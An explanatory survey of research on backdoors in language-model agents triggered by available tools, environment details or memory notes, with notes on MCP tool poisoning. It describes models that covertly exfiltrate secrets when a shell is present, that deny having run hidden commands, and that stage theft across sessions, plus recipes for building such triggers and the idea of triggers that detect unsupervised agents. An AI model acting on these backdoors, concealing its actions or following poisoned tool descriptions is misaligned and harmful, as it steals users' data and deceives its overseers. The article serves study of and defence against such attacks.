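# AI agent backdoors triggered by available tools and the surrounding environment

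## How an agent sees its tools and what a backdoor is

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only under a particular condition. Researchers call the condition the trigger and the behaviour the payload. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing gives its owner no reason to suspect a backdoor. In a chatbot, the direct damage is limited to bad text. But companies and programmers now run language models as agents, in a loop where the model chooses actions, software carries them out and the results return to the model. An agent's payload can be a command that runs on someone's computer, and its trigger can be the set of available tools, the contents of a file or the date, as well as a phrase that someone types.

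### The agent loop

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments coded as integers, and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file on its own, so the software around it, called the harness, does that. The harness gives the model a tool list, which contains the names, descriptions and input formats of the functions the model may call, such as a shell (which runs typed commands) or an email sender. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The harness parses this call, runs the function and adds the result to the context, which is everything the model reads before it acts next.

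When a programmer types a request into a coding agent, the harness puts other text before it in the model's input. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "Find leftover TODOs", where TODOs are notes that programmers leave in code to mark unfinished work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what precedes a request in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The input includes general instructions, which most harnesses put in a system prompt, and a tool list, which for Codex holds a shell, a planning tool, web search and any tools the user has connected. A message describes the sandbox, meaning the limits on which folders the agent may write to and whether it can reach the network. Standing instructions follow, which can include a project file named AGENTS.md, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). After them come a short message giving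 the current folder and the type of shell, and finally the programmer's request.

At the first step of the loop, the model reads all of this and emits a shell call that searches the project for "TODO". The harness runs the search and appends both the call and its output, say four lines from three files. At the second step, the model reads the whole context again, now including the four lines, and emits a call to open one of the files to check whether the note there is out of date. The harness appends the file's text. At the third step, the model writes a reply to the programmer instead of a call, and the turn ends.

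Real turns can be far longer; Bolin mentions hundreds of calls in one. Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The context therefore includes the tool list at every step. It also keeps every line the agent has read, until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Some harnesses also save notes as memory and load them into later sessions.

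Only one of these pieces comes from the person typing:

| Part of the context | Who or what supplies it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness's developer or the company deploying the agent | General rules for a coding assistant |
| Tool list | Whoever configures the agent, and the operators of any connected tool servers | A shell, a planner, web search |
| Environment details | The harness, from the machine it runs on | Current folder, type of shell |
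| Project instructions | Anyone who can edit the project's files | AGENTS.md |
| User request | The user | "Find leftover TODOs" |
| Tool results | The files, web pages and programs that the tools reach | Four matching lines, then one file |
| Memory | Earlier sessions | Notes on the project from last week |

Syros and colleagues write the loop in symbols. At step k the harness presents a context cₖ, and the model, whose weights (learned numbers) are θ, returns an action aₖ = f(cₖ; θ). The action is either a final message or a tool call. The harness executes any tool call and gets back an observation oₖ. The next context is then cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ), where ⊕ means appending. In practice f usually involves some randomness, so the same context can lead to different actions. But the formula's only inputs are the context and the weights, so when an agent does something harmful that its user never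 asked for, the cause lies in one of these or in how they interact.

### A rule from context to action

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network comes from image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign detector on data that included mislabeled pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them. The detector then classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a detector trained only on clean data. Even after the network was retrained to recognize Swedish signs instead of American ones, a sticker reduced its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

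Gu and colleagues also explained the attack intuitively by describing two networks side by side. One reads the sign, the other looks for the sticker, and a last layer lets the second override the first. An attacker who isn't allowed to change the network's design has to get the same effect by finding suitable weights for the existing network, so a backdoored model has no extra component to find and delete.

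*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent backdoor as a rule with two cases. If the trigger appears in what the agent observes, the model follows a malicious policy; otherwise it follows the policy that a clean model would. A policy here is a mapping from observations to probabilities over actions. The paper's notation treats the trigger as something contained in the observation, which suits a string or a web-page element. *BadNets* defines a trigger more loosely, as any function that returns 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, which fits tools better. Such a function could return 1 whenever the tool list includes a shell. A compound trigger could return 1 only when the tool list includes a shell and the request mentions invoices.

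Two conditional probabilities describe how well the rule works:

- Attack success rate = Pr(payload | trigger present)
- False-trigger rate = Pr(payload | trigger absent)

An attacker wants the attack success rate near 1 and the false-trigger rate near 0, since each false trigger could expose the backdoor. At a false-trigger rate of one in a thousand, an agent that handles ten thousand untriggered sessions would misfire about ten times. The attacker also wants the model to keep performing its normal tasks well. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy only if the agent still completes its tasks while the attack success rate is high.

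A backdoor's success rate and false-trigger rate both depend on how a study defines a payload and chooses its trials. Syros and colleagues count a success when the model emits the attacker's call and the harness accepts it. This doesn't establish harm, because an accepted command can still fail. For a compound trigger, the informative untriggered trials contain one condition without the other, and a study that omits them can report a misleading false-trigger rate of zero. Even with suitable trials, seeing no false triggers in 100 of them is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. A tester who never offers the model a shell measures only the false-trigger rate of a shell-triggered backdoor, so a well-made backdoored model gets the same score as a clean one.

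### Conditions that nobody types

A model can detect a tool only through tokens, because the tool list reaches it as text like the rest of the prompt. Descriptions of these attacks often say that the backdoor depends on the agent's tools "rather than on prompt text", which is not literally true. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its developer documentation that its service builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the customer has written. Similarly, Codex sends its tool list as structured data, which the server turns into part of the prompt.

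The difference is who writes that text. In Codex, the client program sets the tool list, and nothing in the user's message changes it. Many harnesses also fetch tool definitions from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The MCP specification allows a server's tool list to change over time and to vary with the requester's permissions. Two employees can therefore type the same sentence into the same agent, and the trigger may be present in only one of the resulting contexts.

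So neither the user nor the attacker has to type a trigger. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, for instance, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model whose payload appears on the first turn of a conversation whenever a shell is available, whatever the user asks for. Filtering user input doesn't help, because the input is harmless. Filtering the tool list would mean removing the shell, and a coding agent is not much use without one. Rewording the tool's description is easier, but it works only if the model has learned to respond to the wording rather than to the presence of a shell.

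Other parts of the context can also act as triggers. Some of the triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) are single fields of the system prompt that record the user's location or network address. The model in *SilentCall* (2026) adds a harmful call when the system date falls in 2026. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a directory that contains a specific file. In the search for TODOs, that could be any file the agent lists along the way.

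This changes who sets off a backdoor. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* that with earlier language-model backdoors, only the attacker knew the trigger and typically had to supply it. Their shopping agents reacted to the word "sneakers" in a customer's request or to Adidas products in the search results, so ordinary customers would set off the backdoor without knowing it. A shell in the tool list is an even more common condition, since coding agents normally have one. An attacker who uses it as the trigger can't choose when the backdoor activates, but reaches nearly every user.

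### Compromised weights and misled models

An attacker can also manipulate an agent through its context, even if its weights are clean. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

Tool poisoning is a kind of injection that is easy to confuse with a tool-list trigger because it also arrives through the tool list. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name. The security company wrote a tool supposedly for adding two numbers and put instructions in its description for the model to read private files first and pass their contents along. The coding agent Cursor followed the instructions and showed its user a simplified confirmation box that left out the stolen text. In a second test, the adding tool's description said that all email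 had to go to a different address "when this tool is available", and Cursor then misdirected messages through a separate, trustworthy email tool. A server can also replace a harmless description with a malicious one after the user has approved it.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how widely this worked. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added a poisoned description to the context and recorded which tool calls the models made in response to harmless requests. Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average, and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Those models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The paper's finding about where commands are placed remains more relevant. Earlier injection tests had placed malicious commands in tool results, and when Wang and colleagues moved those commands into tool descriptions,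 success fell almost to zero. They argue that a bare command in a description gives the model no occasion to act on it, whereas an effective description also specifies when to act and includes a plausible reason.

An effective poisoned description states a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", much like the rule in a backdoored model. Because the rule is in the description, anyone who reads the full text can find it, and deleting the description removes it. *MCP-ITP* (2026) accordingly classes tool poisoning as a specialised indirect prompt injection. With a tool-list backdoor, the descriptions are accurate and the rule is in the model's weights. In principle, one can tell the two apart by putting a trusted model into the same context. A backdoor's payload will disappear, but an injection may still work.

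An agent can still have a backdoor when its model's weights are clean. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists memory, prompts, plugins and harness settings as places where an attacker can plant a dormant compromise after a model's release. An injection can also lead to a backdoor in the weights. Developers often train a cheaper agent on recorded sessions of a stronger one, and Boisvert and colleagues showed that if a page containing an injection misleads the stronger agent during those sessions, the cheaper one can learn and retain the association between the trigger and the stronger agent's response.

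### Who could plant one

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs some influence over training. The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only add material to the training data, by supplying recorded agent sessions, controlling a web page that a data-collecting agent visits, or publishing text that a developer later scrapes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies the last case, assuming that the attacker does not know the training recipe and that the developer's later training is clean. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 documents could backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

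Insiders are better placed because they may be able to alter the data or the training run directly. Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats to the most advanced models, along with nation-states, terrorist organisations and AI agents that pursue their own aims.

An attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model has the most freedom. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and public hubs host many fine-tuned models that anyone can download and connect to a harness. In the threat model of Syros and colleagues, this attacker chooses the data, the training method, the trigger and the payload. The attacker can also easily study the target, because anyone who runs a harness with a local model can read every prompt and tool definition the harness sends, even if the harness is proprietary. After publication, the attacker cannot control who downloads the model or which harness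 they use. A trigger that depends on something most harnesses provide, such as a shell, therefore suits this attacker well.

People who download a model have few ways to check what they are getting. Some earlier model files ran malicious code when opened, and hubs and developers responded with formats that store only numbers. Haryati and Zychlinski argue that a file in such a format can be safe to load but still malicious to run. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, and Syros and colleagues note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model has no backdoors. Good performance doesn't rule out a backdoor either, since some of the models that Syros and colleagues backdoored beat the clean originals on standard coding benchmarks. Results like that persuade people to download a model.

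## Backdoors that fire on which tools are offered

In October and November 2026, two teams reported models whose hidden behaviour depends on the tool list. Haryati and Zychlinski used the presence of a shell as the trigger. Syros and colleagues required both a tool and a string, which confines their payload to one company's harness. The models are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Both teams had to build training examples that stopped the model from learning a simpler trigger instead.

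### A shell as the trigger

Haryati and Zychlinski fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model with 8 billion parameters. If the context contains evidence of a shell on the first turn of a conversation, their version issues a single command that reads a secret from the agent's environment and sends it to the attacker, then answers the user. It behaves normally on later turns. The tests used a fake secret. In one recorded conversation, the user asks for the capital of France, the harness runs the hidden command, and the model replies with a short paragraph about Paris.

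This is technically a compound trigger, because it requires both a first turn and a shell. Every conversation has a first turn, so only the availability of a shell varies between deployments.

Haryati and Zychlinski varied the context in the training examples that contained the payload. If every one had included the same description of a shell, the model could have learned to respond to a phrase in that description, and a harness with different wording would not have triggered the backdoor. A phrase that appears in only a few examples is a poor predictor of the payload. Some examples had a standard tool list in the system prompt, some had a paraphrase of it, and some had only a persona with no mention of tools. User messages came from 18 subject areas. The examples also used five call formats, meaning the syntax in which a model writes a tool call, such as XML tags, Python-style functions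 or the structured format of OpenAI's programming interface.

With variety alone, the model could still have learned an even simpler rule, which is to run the command every time. Just under a quarter of the training examples therefore showed the model behaving normally. About half of these had no tools, to teach the model to run the command only when tools are available. The rest had a shell but started mid-conversation, to teach it to run the command only on the first turn.

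An earlier version of the model wrongly depended on the wording of the prompt, but it still passed the automatic check that Haryati and Zychlinski ran on each saved copy, because the check used only prompts with a standard tool list.

The main test crossed the five call formats with nine sandbox configurations, for 45 cells. The model had a shell in eight configurations and no tools in the ninth. It issued its command in all 40 cells with a shell and in none of the five without one, and it never repeated the command in two follow-up turns. In 15 of the 40 cells, the command ran but failed quietly because the sandbox lacked something the payload needed, such as the secret itself or a network connection. The original Qwen3-8B never attempted anything similar in 24 cells of the same harness.

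The matrix tests the trigger less thoroughly than its size suggests. Nothing in the context reveals a missing secret or a broken network connection before the model's first call, so the eight configurations with a shell look largely alike to the model when it either acts or doesn't, apart from differences in the user's first message. Those configurations show that the payload works despite faults, while the evidence about the trigger comes from comparing shell with no shell in five formats. Because the control removed every tool, it can't distinguish a model that responds to a shell from one that responds to any tool. None of the reported trials offered only a tool other than a shell, such as a calculator.

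The command was the same string wherever it appeared. The model seems to have memorised it and learned to put it in whichever call format the context requires, with no sign of a general aim of stealing secrets.

Haryati and Zychlinski tested whether instructions in the system prompt could switch such behaviour off. They wrote four additions to the prompt, including one that disabled all "startup and self-diagnostic routines" and one that prohibited tool use unless the user asked for a command. They tried each addition in all five formats, with the shell still in the context, and the model issued the command in all 20 trials. The training mix they describe has no examples in which an instruction cancels the command, so it would not have taught the model to follow such instructions.

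Haryati and Zychlinski also asked the model, in ten trials, to list any commands it had run before answering, and it never disclosed the hidden one. It typically replied that it had no visibility into its own internal operations, which is misleading because earlier calls normally stay in the context. But the training data had taught the model to deflect in this way, so the trials measure how well it learned that response and show little about what it could report. Ten trials without a disclosure are also compatible with a true disclosure rate of up to about 26%.

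The backdoor barely interfered with the user's tasks. On 12 short chat and coding tasks, the original model passed 11 and the modified one passed 12. The modified model began all six coding tasks with the hidden command, which added one step to each.

### A string that works only alongside CronList

Syros and colleagues built a more selective backdoor. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to respond to a string in a tool result, such as the text of a file, but only if the harness also offers a tool called CronList. This tool belongs to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes it as listing the scheduled tasks in a session. The payload is a shell command that doesn't use CronList. Syros and colleagues chose the tool because other harnesses don't have it, so its presence shows that the victim is running Claude Code.

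They define the intended behaviour as follows:

f(τ(x); θ\*) = π(y) if t ∈ T, and y if t ∉ T

Here x is an ordinary context and y the action that a clean model would take. τ(x) is the same context with the string inserted, π(y) is the action with the payload, and θ\* stands for the weights after training. T is the set of tools that the harness offers, and t is CronList. The formula covers only contexts that contain the string. Without the string, the model should return y whatever the tools are. That makes four cases, and Syros and colleagues measured how often the payload appeared in each of them under Claude Code:

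| String in context | CronList in tool list | Intended action | Payload rate, 4B model | Payload rate, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Payload | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| Yes | No | Normal | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | Normal | 0% | 5.0% |
| No | No | Normal | 0% | 1.0% |

The first two rows are attack success rates, and the last two are false-trigger rates. Syros and colleagues also ran both models in Pi, an open-source coding harness without CronList. The string produced the payload in 0% of Pi trials for both models. Without the string, the false-trigger rate was 0% for the smaller model and 2.0% for the larger.

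The middle rows matter in training because the top and bottom rows alone don't single out the rule the attacker wants. Those rows show the payload when both conditions hold and normal behaviour when neither does. Four rules fit these examples perfectly: respond to the string, respond to the tool, respond to either, or respond only to both, which is what the attacker wants. Adding examples with the string but no CronList rules out "the string" and "either". Adding examples with CronList but no string rules out "the tool", leaving only the rule that requires both.

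Those rows come from matched counterfactuals. Each is a copy of a poisoned example with one of the two conditions removed, in which the model carries on with its task. Because the task, files and earlier steps are the same in both versions, the missing condition is the best available explanation for the difference in behaviour. Syros and colleagues first removed CronList from every recorded session, then put it back only where they wanted it, so that its presence wouldn't depend on how the sessions happened to be recorded.

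The idea predates agent backdoors of this kind. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used two trigger words, one in the instruction and one in the text to be processed, and added "negative" examples with incomplete triggers. In one setting, the instruction word alone falsely triggered a 6-billion-parameter model that labels the emotion in a message in 3.44% of trials, compared with 35.11% when there were half as many negative examples.

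Training on all four combinations of two conditions may not be enough if one condition is much easier to detect than the other. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) did this with a rare token and a minimum input length, but the model still partly responded to the token alone. The backdoor depended on both conditions only after training included extra negative examples just below the length threshold. The CronList backdoor probably has a similar imbalance, because the string is distinctive and appears just before the model acts, while the tool is one entry in a list near the beginning of a long context.

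Syros and colleagues' training sessions also offered different tools than their tests, because they came from a different version of Claude Code. The full harness has about 40 tools, and the test configuration kept only a few. A model trained on such data might respond to an incidental feature of the list, such as which tool is in a certain position, and the backdoor would then fail when the list changed. So they shuffled the order of the tools in each training session.

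A model could realistically learn to respond to a tool's position in the list. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, normally presents its tool descriptions in alphabetical order. Shuffling them hardly changed performance on tasks where the tools were useful but changed it considerably on the others.

Syros and colleagues needed training examples from a second harness because backdoors carry over between harnesses by default. When they used Claude Code sessions to train a backdoor triggered by the string alone and ran it in Pi without adaptation, it still succeeded in 74.0% of trials with the smaller model and 77.0% with the larger. For the CronList version, they converted half of the examples with the string but no CronList to Pi's format, using Pi's system prompt, tool definitions and call syntax. In the examples with the string but no CronList, they also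 wrote a reason for not acting into the model's visible reasoning.

The tool condition seems to have made the backdoor less reliable in the smaller model, where it succeeded in 62.8% of trials. String-only versions with the same proportion of poisoned data succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials at both model sizes. The larger model's 95.0% with the tool condition is at the top of that range. The zeros in the second row are the most convincing result, because the string was present every time and only the tool list had changed.

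The larger model's false triggers are harder to interpret. The standard test suite has 100 runs per condition, 20 on each of five code repositories. If this experiment used the full suite, 5.0% means five runs and 1.0% means one, which is too few to conclude that CronList on its own makes a misfire more likely. In both settings without CronList, the larger model misfired once or twice when the string was absent and never when it was present. This could easily be chance, but it could also be an effect of the training examples that taught the model to hold back when it saw the string without the tool.

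The 0% result in Pi is weaker evidence than it appears, because the training data included Pi as a place where the string should do nothing. The test therefore shows that the model learned a case it had been taught. Syros and colleagues report no test of this version in a third harness, such as Codex. They also did not add CronList to Pi, which would have shown whether the model was responding to the missing tool or to some other difference between the two products.

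### Three ways in which tool-list triggers differ

The two designs differ in whether the tool alone is enough to trigger the backdoor. A trigger can also depend on one named tool or any tool of a certain class, and it can require the tool to be present or absent.

In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a backdoor that an initial string activates. The models then wait, over several sessions, until the harness offers a suitable class of tools, such as file-system or network tools. In one variant, the model collects data through email tools if it has no file-system tools, so its behaviour depends partly on the absence of a class of tools.

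| Other condition needed | Tools that count | Trigger is presence | Trigger is absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One named tool | Not clearly tested | Untested |
| None | A class of tools | A shell, though possibly any tool (Haryati and Zychlinski) | Untested |
| Yes | One named tool | CronList plus a string (Syros and colleagues) | Untested |
| Yes | A class of tools | File-system or network tools plus stored state (Dai and colleagues) | Only as one branch of a longer attack (Dai and colleagues) |

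It is unclear how broad the shell backdoor's trigger is. Haryati and Zychlinski describe the condition as the availability of a shell tool, which sounds like a class of tools, since harnesses give their shells different names. But all their payload examples involved the same kind of tool, and we can't tell from the trials whether the model would respond to a shell with an unfamiliar name, or to a tool that isn't a shell. The condition could be narrower or much broader than its designers intended.

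These differences affect who is exposed and how easily an auditor could meet the condition. If the trigger is a shell, which nearly every coding agent offers, an auditor can meet the condition without guessing. A compound trigger reaches fewer people and is harder to set off by accident. Relying on one named tool is also risky for the attacker because products change. According to Anthropic, one of Claude Code's tools appears only from a certain version onwards and only when a related feature is on, and developers can give a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) its own restricted list of tools. A backdoor that depends on CronList might stop working if Anthropic renamed the tool or a developer left it out.

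The largest gap is in backdoors triggered by a tool's absence. Such a trigger could matter in practice because a missing tool can indicate whether an agent is supervised. Claude Code, for instance, has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions, and an agent without one may be running unattended. Nothing in the mechanism rules out an absence trigger. Both backdoored models already behave differently when a tool is missing, although in the published designs the missing tool leads to normal behaviour. An absence might still be harder for a model to learn because no token marks it, and the 4-billion-parameter model had difficulty even with a tool that was present.

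A tool like CronList is also untested as a sufficient trigger, without a string. An attacker could learn from such a test whether a model can be trained to act on one unremarkable entry in a long list. Syros and colleagues trained their models not to act on the tool alone, so the third row of their truth table doesn't show whether a model could learn to do so.

### A concept or a pattern in the text

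Both papers define the trigger by what the harness offers. A model sees tools only as text, so it could meet either definition by learning something like "I can run commands here", which would apply however the tools were worded. It could also do so by recognising surface features that usually accompany a tool, such as the word "CronList" or the layout of a tool definition.

Haryati and Zychlinski provide the most evidence on this. In a follow-up, they varied the system prompt while keeping a working sandbox. They used three personas without a tool list, no system message, and one reworded description of the shell. They tried each with the five trained formats and a sixth that was not in the training data, for a total of 30 cells. In the structured format, tools arrive in a separate field of the request, so the model receives them whatever the system prompt contains. In the other five, the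 model could learn about a tool only from the prompt text.

| System prompt | Structured format: payload issued | Five text formats: payload issued |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 15 |
| No system message | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Reworded description of the shell | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The pattern fits the idea that the model's behaviour depends on evidence of a tool in its context. The model acted whenever the tools came in the structured field. It did nothing in the 20 cells where the context had no sign of a tool, even though the harness would have executed a command and a fifth of the training examples with the payload had prompts with only a persona. A likely explanation is that, in a text format, those persona-only examples look just like examples with no tools, so the training data paired the same kind of context with the command in some cases and normal behaviour in others.

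Other details suggest that the backdoor responds to surface features. The reworded description came from the pool of paraphrases used in training, so it doesn't test new wording. It described the shell in Python-style syntax, and among the text formats only the Python-style one produced the payload. If the trigger were the availability of a shell, the payload would likely have appeared in the other four cells too. Success with the structured field is also ambiguous, because the model receives that field as text, normally in a fixed layout, and could be responding to the layout alone.

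The sixth format, in which tool calls are JSON documents, is the best test of generalisation. The model saw no examples of this syntax in training, and it issued the command in two of the same nine sandbox configurations as before. Haryati and Zychlinski then tried six opening user messages twice each in a normal sandbox. Two messages produced the payload both times and the other four never did, so the payload appeared in 4 of 12 runs. If the model had a clean concept of tool availability, the user's message would make no difference, as it apparently made none in the trained formats. But when the model didn't issue the command, the experiment can't show whether it failed to recognise the shell or recognised it but failed to connect the memorised command with an unfamiliar syntax.

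Research on ordinary models makes it plausible that models rely on surface features, at least at this size. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that Llama3.1-8B, which is about as large as the shell-triggered model, chose the right tool 58.1% of the time with the original tool names and 37.1% of the time when the names had small spelling changes but the descriptions stayed the same.

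*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) includes a related test in which some tool names were shuffled, so a name could appear with another tool's description. Replacing all names with neutral labels forced the models to use the descriptions and narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted tool lists for every model, in several cases by more than half. The models could evidently use the descriptions, but the names had misled them. These studies test how a model picks a tool for a task rather than how it detects that a tool is present, so they can't establish what a backdoored model has learned.

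There is hardly any direct evidence of which cue triggers the CronList backdoor. A fixed position is unlikely because the tool order was shuffled, and the number of tools is unlikely because the test list differed from the training list. The formula's condition, t ∈ T, describes membership in a set, but the results are equally compatible with a model that searches the context for the word "CronList". Syros and colleagues did not test the tool under a different name with the same description, or give its name to a tool with a different function.

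Another useful control would be to put the word "CronList" in a file without offering the tool. Huang and colleagues found that their model still responded when both trigger words appeared in the same part of the prompt, although they had always been in separate parts during training. They had to add more negative examples to prevent this. A model that is similarly insensitive to location might respond to a mention of CronList in a project's documentation as if the tool were available, and the backdoor would then work in harnesses that don't offer the tool.

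The shell-triggered model needs different controls. Offering it only a harmless tool would show whether it responds to shells in particular, and offering a shell with a new name and an original description would show how far it has generalised. *MetaBackdoor* reports this kind of analysis for its length-triggered model. The experimenters kept the words of short inputs the same and changed only the position numbers that encode how far apart the words are. Tripling the distances raised the rate of the attacker's chosen answer from 24.2%, its normal frequency, to 100%. Adding padding that the model ignores had no effect. These results showed that the model was responding to relative position and not to the physical length of the input. Nobody has published an equivalent test for tool lists.

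The answer would matter to both researchers and people who run agents, because it determines whether renaming a tool disables the backdoor. The results for Llama3.1-8B suggest that an odd name may also make the agent worse at its job. Renaming would be less dependable against a model trained with varied names. *Hammer* (2024) describes training ordinary tool-using models with random strings in place of function and input names, so that the models must rely on the descriptions. If a backdoored model had learned its trigger this way, the renamed tool would still activate it.

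## Backdoors that wait for the right tools across sessions

The shell and CronList backdoors run within a single session, so an operator can limit the damage by restricting the tools each session offers. For example, an agent can't leak private files in a session that lacks either file tools or network tools. Dai and colleagues built a backdoor that gets around this restriction. In their main experiment, where no session offers both kinds of tools, the agent collects data in a session with file tools, saves it in memory, and sends it in a later session with network tools.

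Each session starts a new conversation, and only the memory store carries over. The harness adds the store's contents to the context at the start of every session. The attacker's string has to appear only once, in a user's prompt. After that, the model keeps notes on the attack's progress in the memory store.

### A state machine kept in memory

Dai and colleagues describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a model that George Mealy published in 1955 for designing circuits. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it reads an input, produces an output and moves to a next state, and both the output and the next state depend on the current state and the input together. Formally, it consists of a set of states S, a set of inputs Σ, a set of outputs Λ, a starting state s₀ and two functions, δ for the next state and λ for the output. If sₖ is the state at the start of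 session k and σₖ is the input, then

(sₖ₊₁, aₖ) = (δ(sₖ, σₖ), λ(sₖ, σₖ))

Here k counts whole sessions, and the action aₖ may take several tool calls. The input has three yes-or-no parts: whether the attacker's string is in the prompt (t), whether the harness offers file tools (f), and whether it offers network tools (n). The functions δ and λ are small enough to write out in full:

| Current state | Input | Action | Next state |
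|---|---|---|---|
| Start | t = 1 | Write the first note | Collect |
| Start | t = 0 | None | Start |
| Collect | f = 1 | Read the target data and save it in memory | Send |
| Collect | f = 0 | Wait | Collect |
| Send | n = 1 | Send the saved data | Done |
| Send | n = 0 | Wait | Send |
| Done | Any | None | Done |

The next table shows the five-session schedule Dai and colleagues used for testing. They required only that session 2 have no file tools and session 4 have no network tools, so the tools shown for sessions 1, 2 and 4 are examples.

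| Session | State at start | Tools besides memory | Hidden action | State at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Email (and the string is in the prompt) | Writes the first note | Collect |
| 2 | Collect | Network | Waits | Collect |
| 3 | Collect | Files | Reads and saves the data | Send |
| 4 | Send | Files | Waits | Send |
| 5 | Send | Network | Sends the data | Done |

The model also does what the user asked in every session. Sessions 2 and 5 offer the same tools, and so do sessions 3 and 4, but the model acts on its backdoor in only one session of each pair. So the tool list alone doesn't determine what the model will do.

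Each row of the rule is still a compound trigger like those described earlier, requiring both a note in memory and a class of tools. But here, the payload in one session writes part of the trigger for the next.

### Why single-session training is enough

Dai and colleagues wrote separate training examples for each transition and never trained the models on a complete attack. Each example covers one session, which starts with a particular note in memory and a particular set of tools. In the example, the model takes the matching action and then continues the user's task.

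This works without the model remembering earlier sessions because everything it needs is in the note and the saved data. If a session starts with the correct note and the model follows the rule, it leaves the correct note for the next session, which can proceed in the same way. The memory store links the steps, so the model has to learn only the individual transitions.

Errors accumulate across steps, however. If each of five steps independently succeeded 95% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Training also differs from use because the experimenters wrote the notes in the training examples, whereas in a real run the model has to continue from whatever it wrote itself.

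An ablation experiment by Dai and colleagues supports the idea that the models learn the steps separately. They replaced the training examples for one transition (the first note, the collection step or the sending step) with ordinary ones, then tested every transition in 100 sessions that began from the correct state. In all four models, the missing step failed every time, while the others mostly still worked.

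The separation wasn't perfect. Without the collection examples, the smaller Qwen model's success at writing the first note fell from 95% to 78%. Success at collecting or sending never changed by more than 2 percentage points as long as that step kept its examples.

### How often the sequence was completed

The four models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues ran each through 100 five-session episodes with the attacker's string and 100 without it, and repeated this three times with different random seeds and different target data. They counted an episode as a full success only if every session went to plan, with the correct notes and exactly one correct submission. These are the averages over the three runs:

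| Model | On plan after session 1 | On plan after session 3 | Full sequence | Any false action | False attempt to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 86.0% | 71.7% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 97.7% | 94.7% | 7.3% | 0.3% |

The last two columns come from the episodes without the string. The network was simulated, so a success means that the model emitted the calls. The full-sequence rate misses some episodes that would harm a victim. In the first run, Llama completed the full sequence in 82 episodes but sent the correct data to the attacker's address in 87. Qwen2.5-7B's full-sequence rate ranged from 66% to 79% across the three runs, but all three used the same trained weights, so this range doesn't show how much the result would vary with retraining.

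The models completed whole sequences less often than their single-step success rates would suggest. Multiplying the five single-step rates from the ablation's fully trained models predicts completion in about 96% of episodes for Llama and 88% for Qwen2.5-7B, but the observed rates were 82.7% and 71.7%. The models may have had trouble with their own notes. The gap could also come from randomness in the main runs, since the single-step tests used deterministic output.

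False activation can do more harm here than in a single-session backdoor, because a first note written by mistake stays in memory and can set off the later steps. Ministral took some attack-related action in 22 of its 300 untriggered episodes, but tried to send anything in only one. Stray notes are also evidence of the backdoor that a user could find by reading the agent's memory.

The backdoor left most ordinary abilities intact. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by less than one percentage point. On WebShop, a simulated online store, three models improved slightly, but Llama's average score fell from 55.3 to 42.4. Someone comparing the backdoored Llama with the original could notice that drop.

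### Branching, looping and accumulating

Dai and colleagues also trained models on three other machines. The branching version can collect data from either files or email, then continues to the same sending step. The four models completed it in 74% to 99% of episodes. No session offered both file and email tools, so the experiment can't show whether the model checks for the absence of file tools, as its design specifies, or uses whichever tools it has. Without the string, Qwen2.5-7B took a false action in 12% of episodes and tried to send data in 3%, while the other three models had no false activations.

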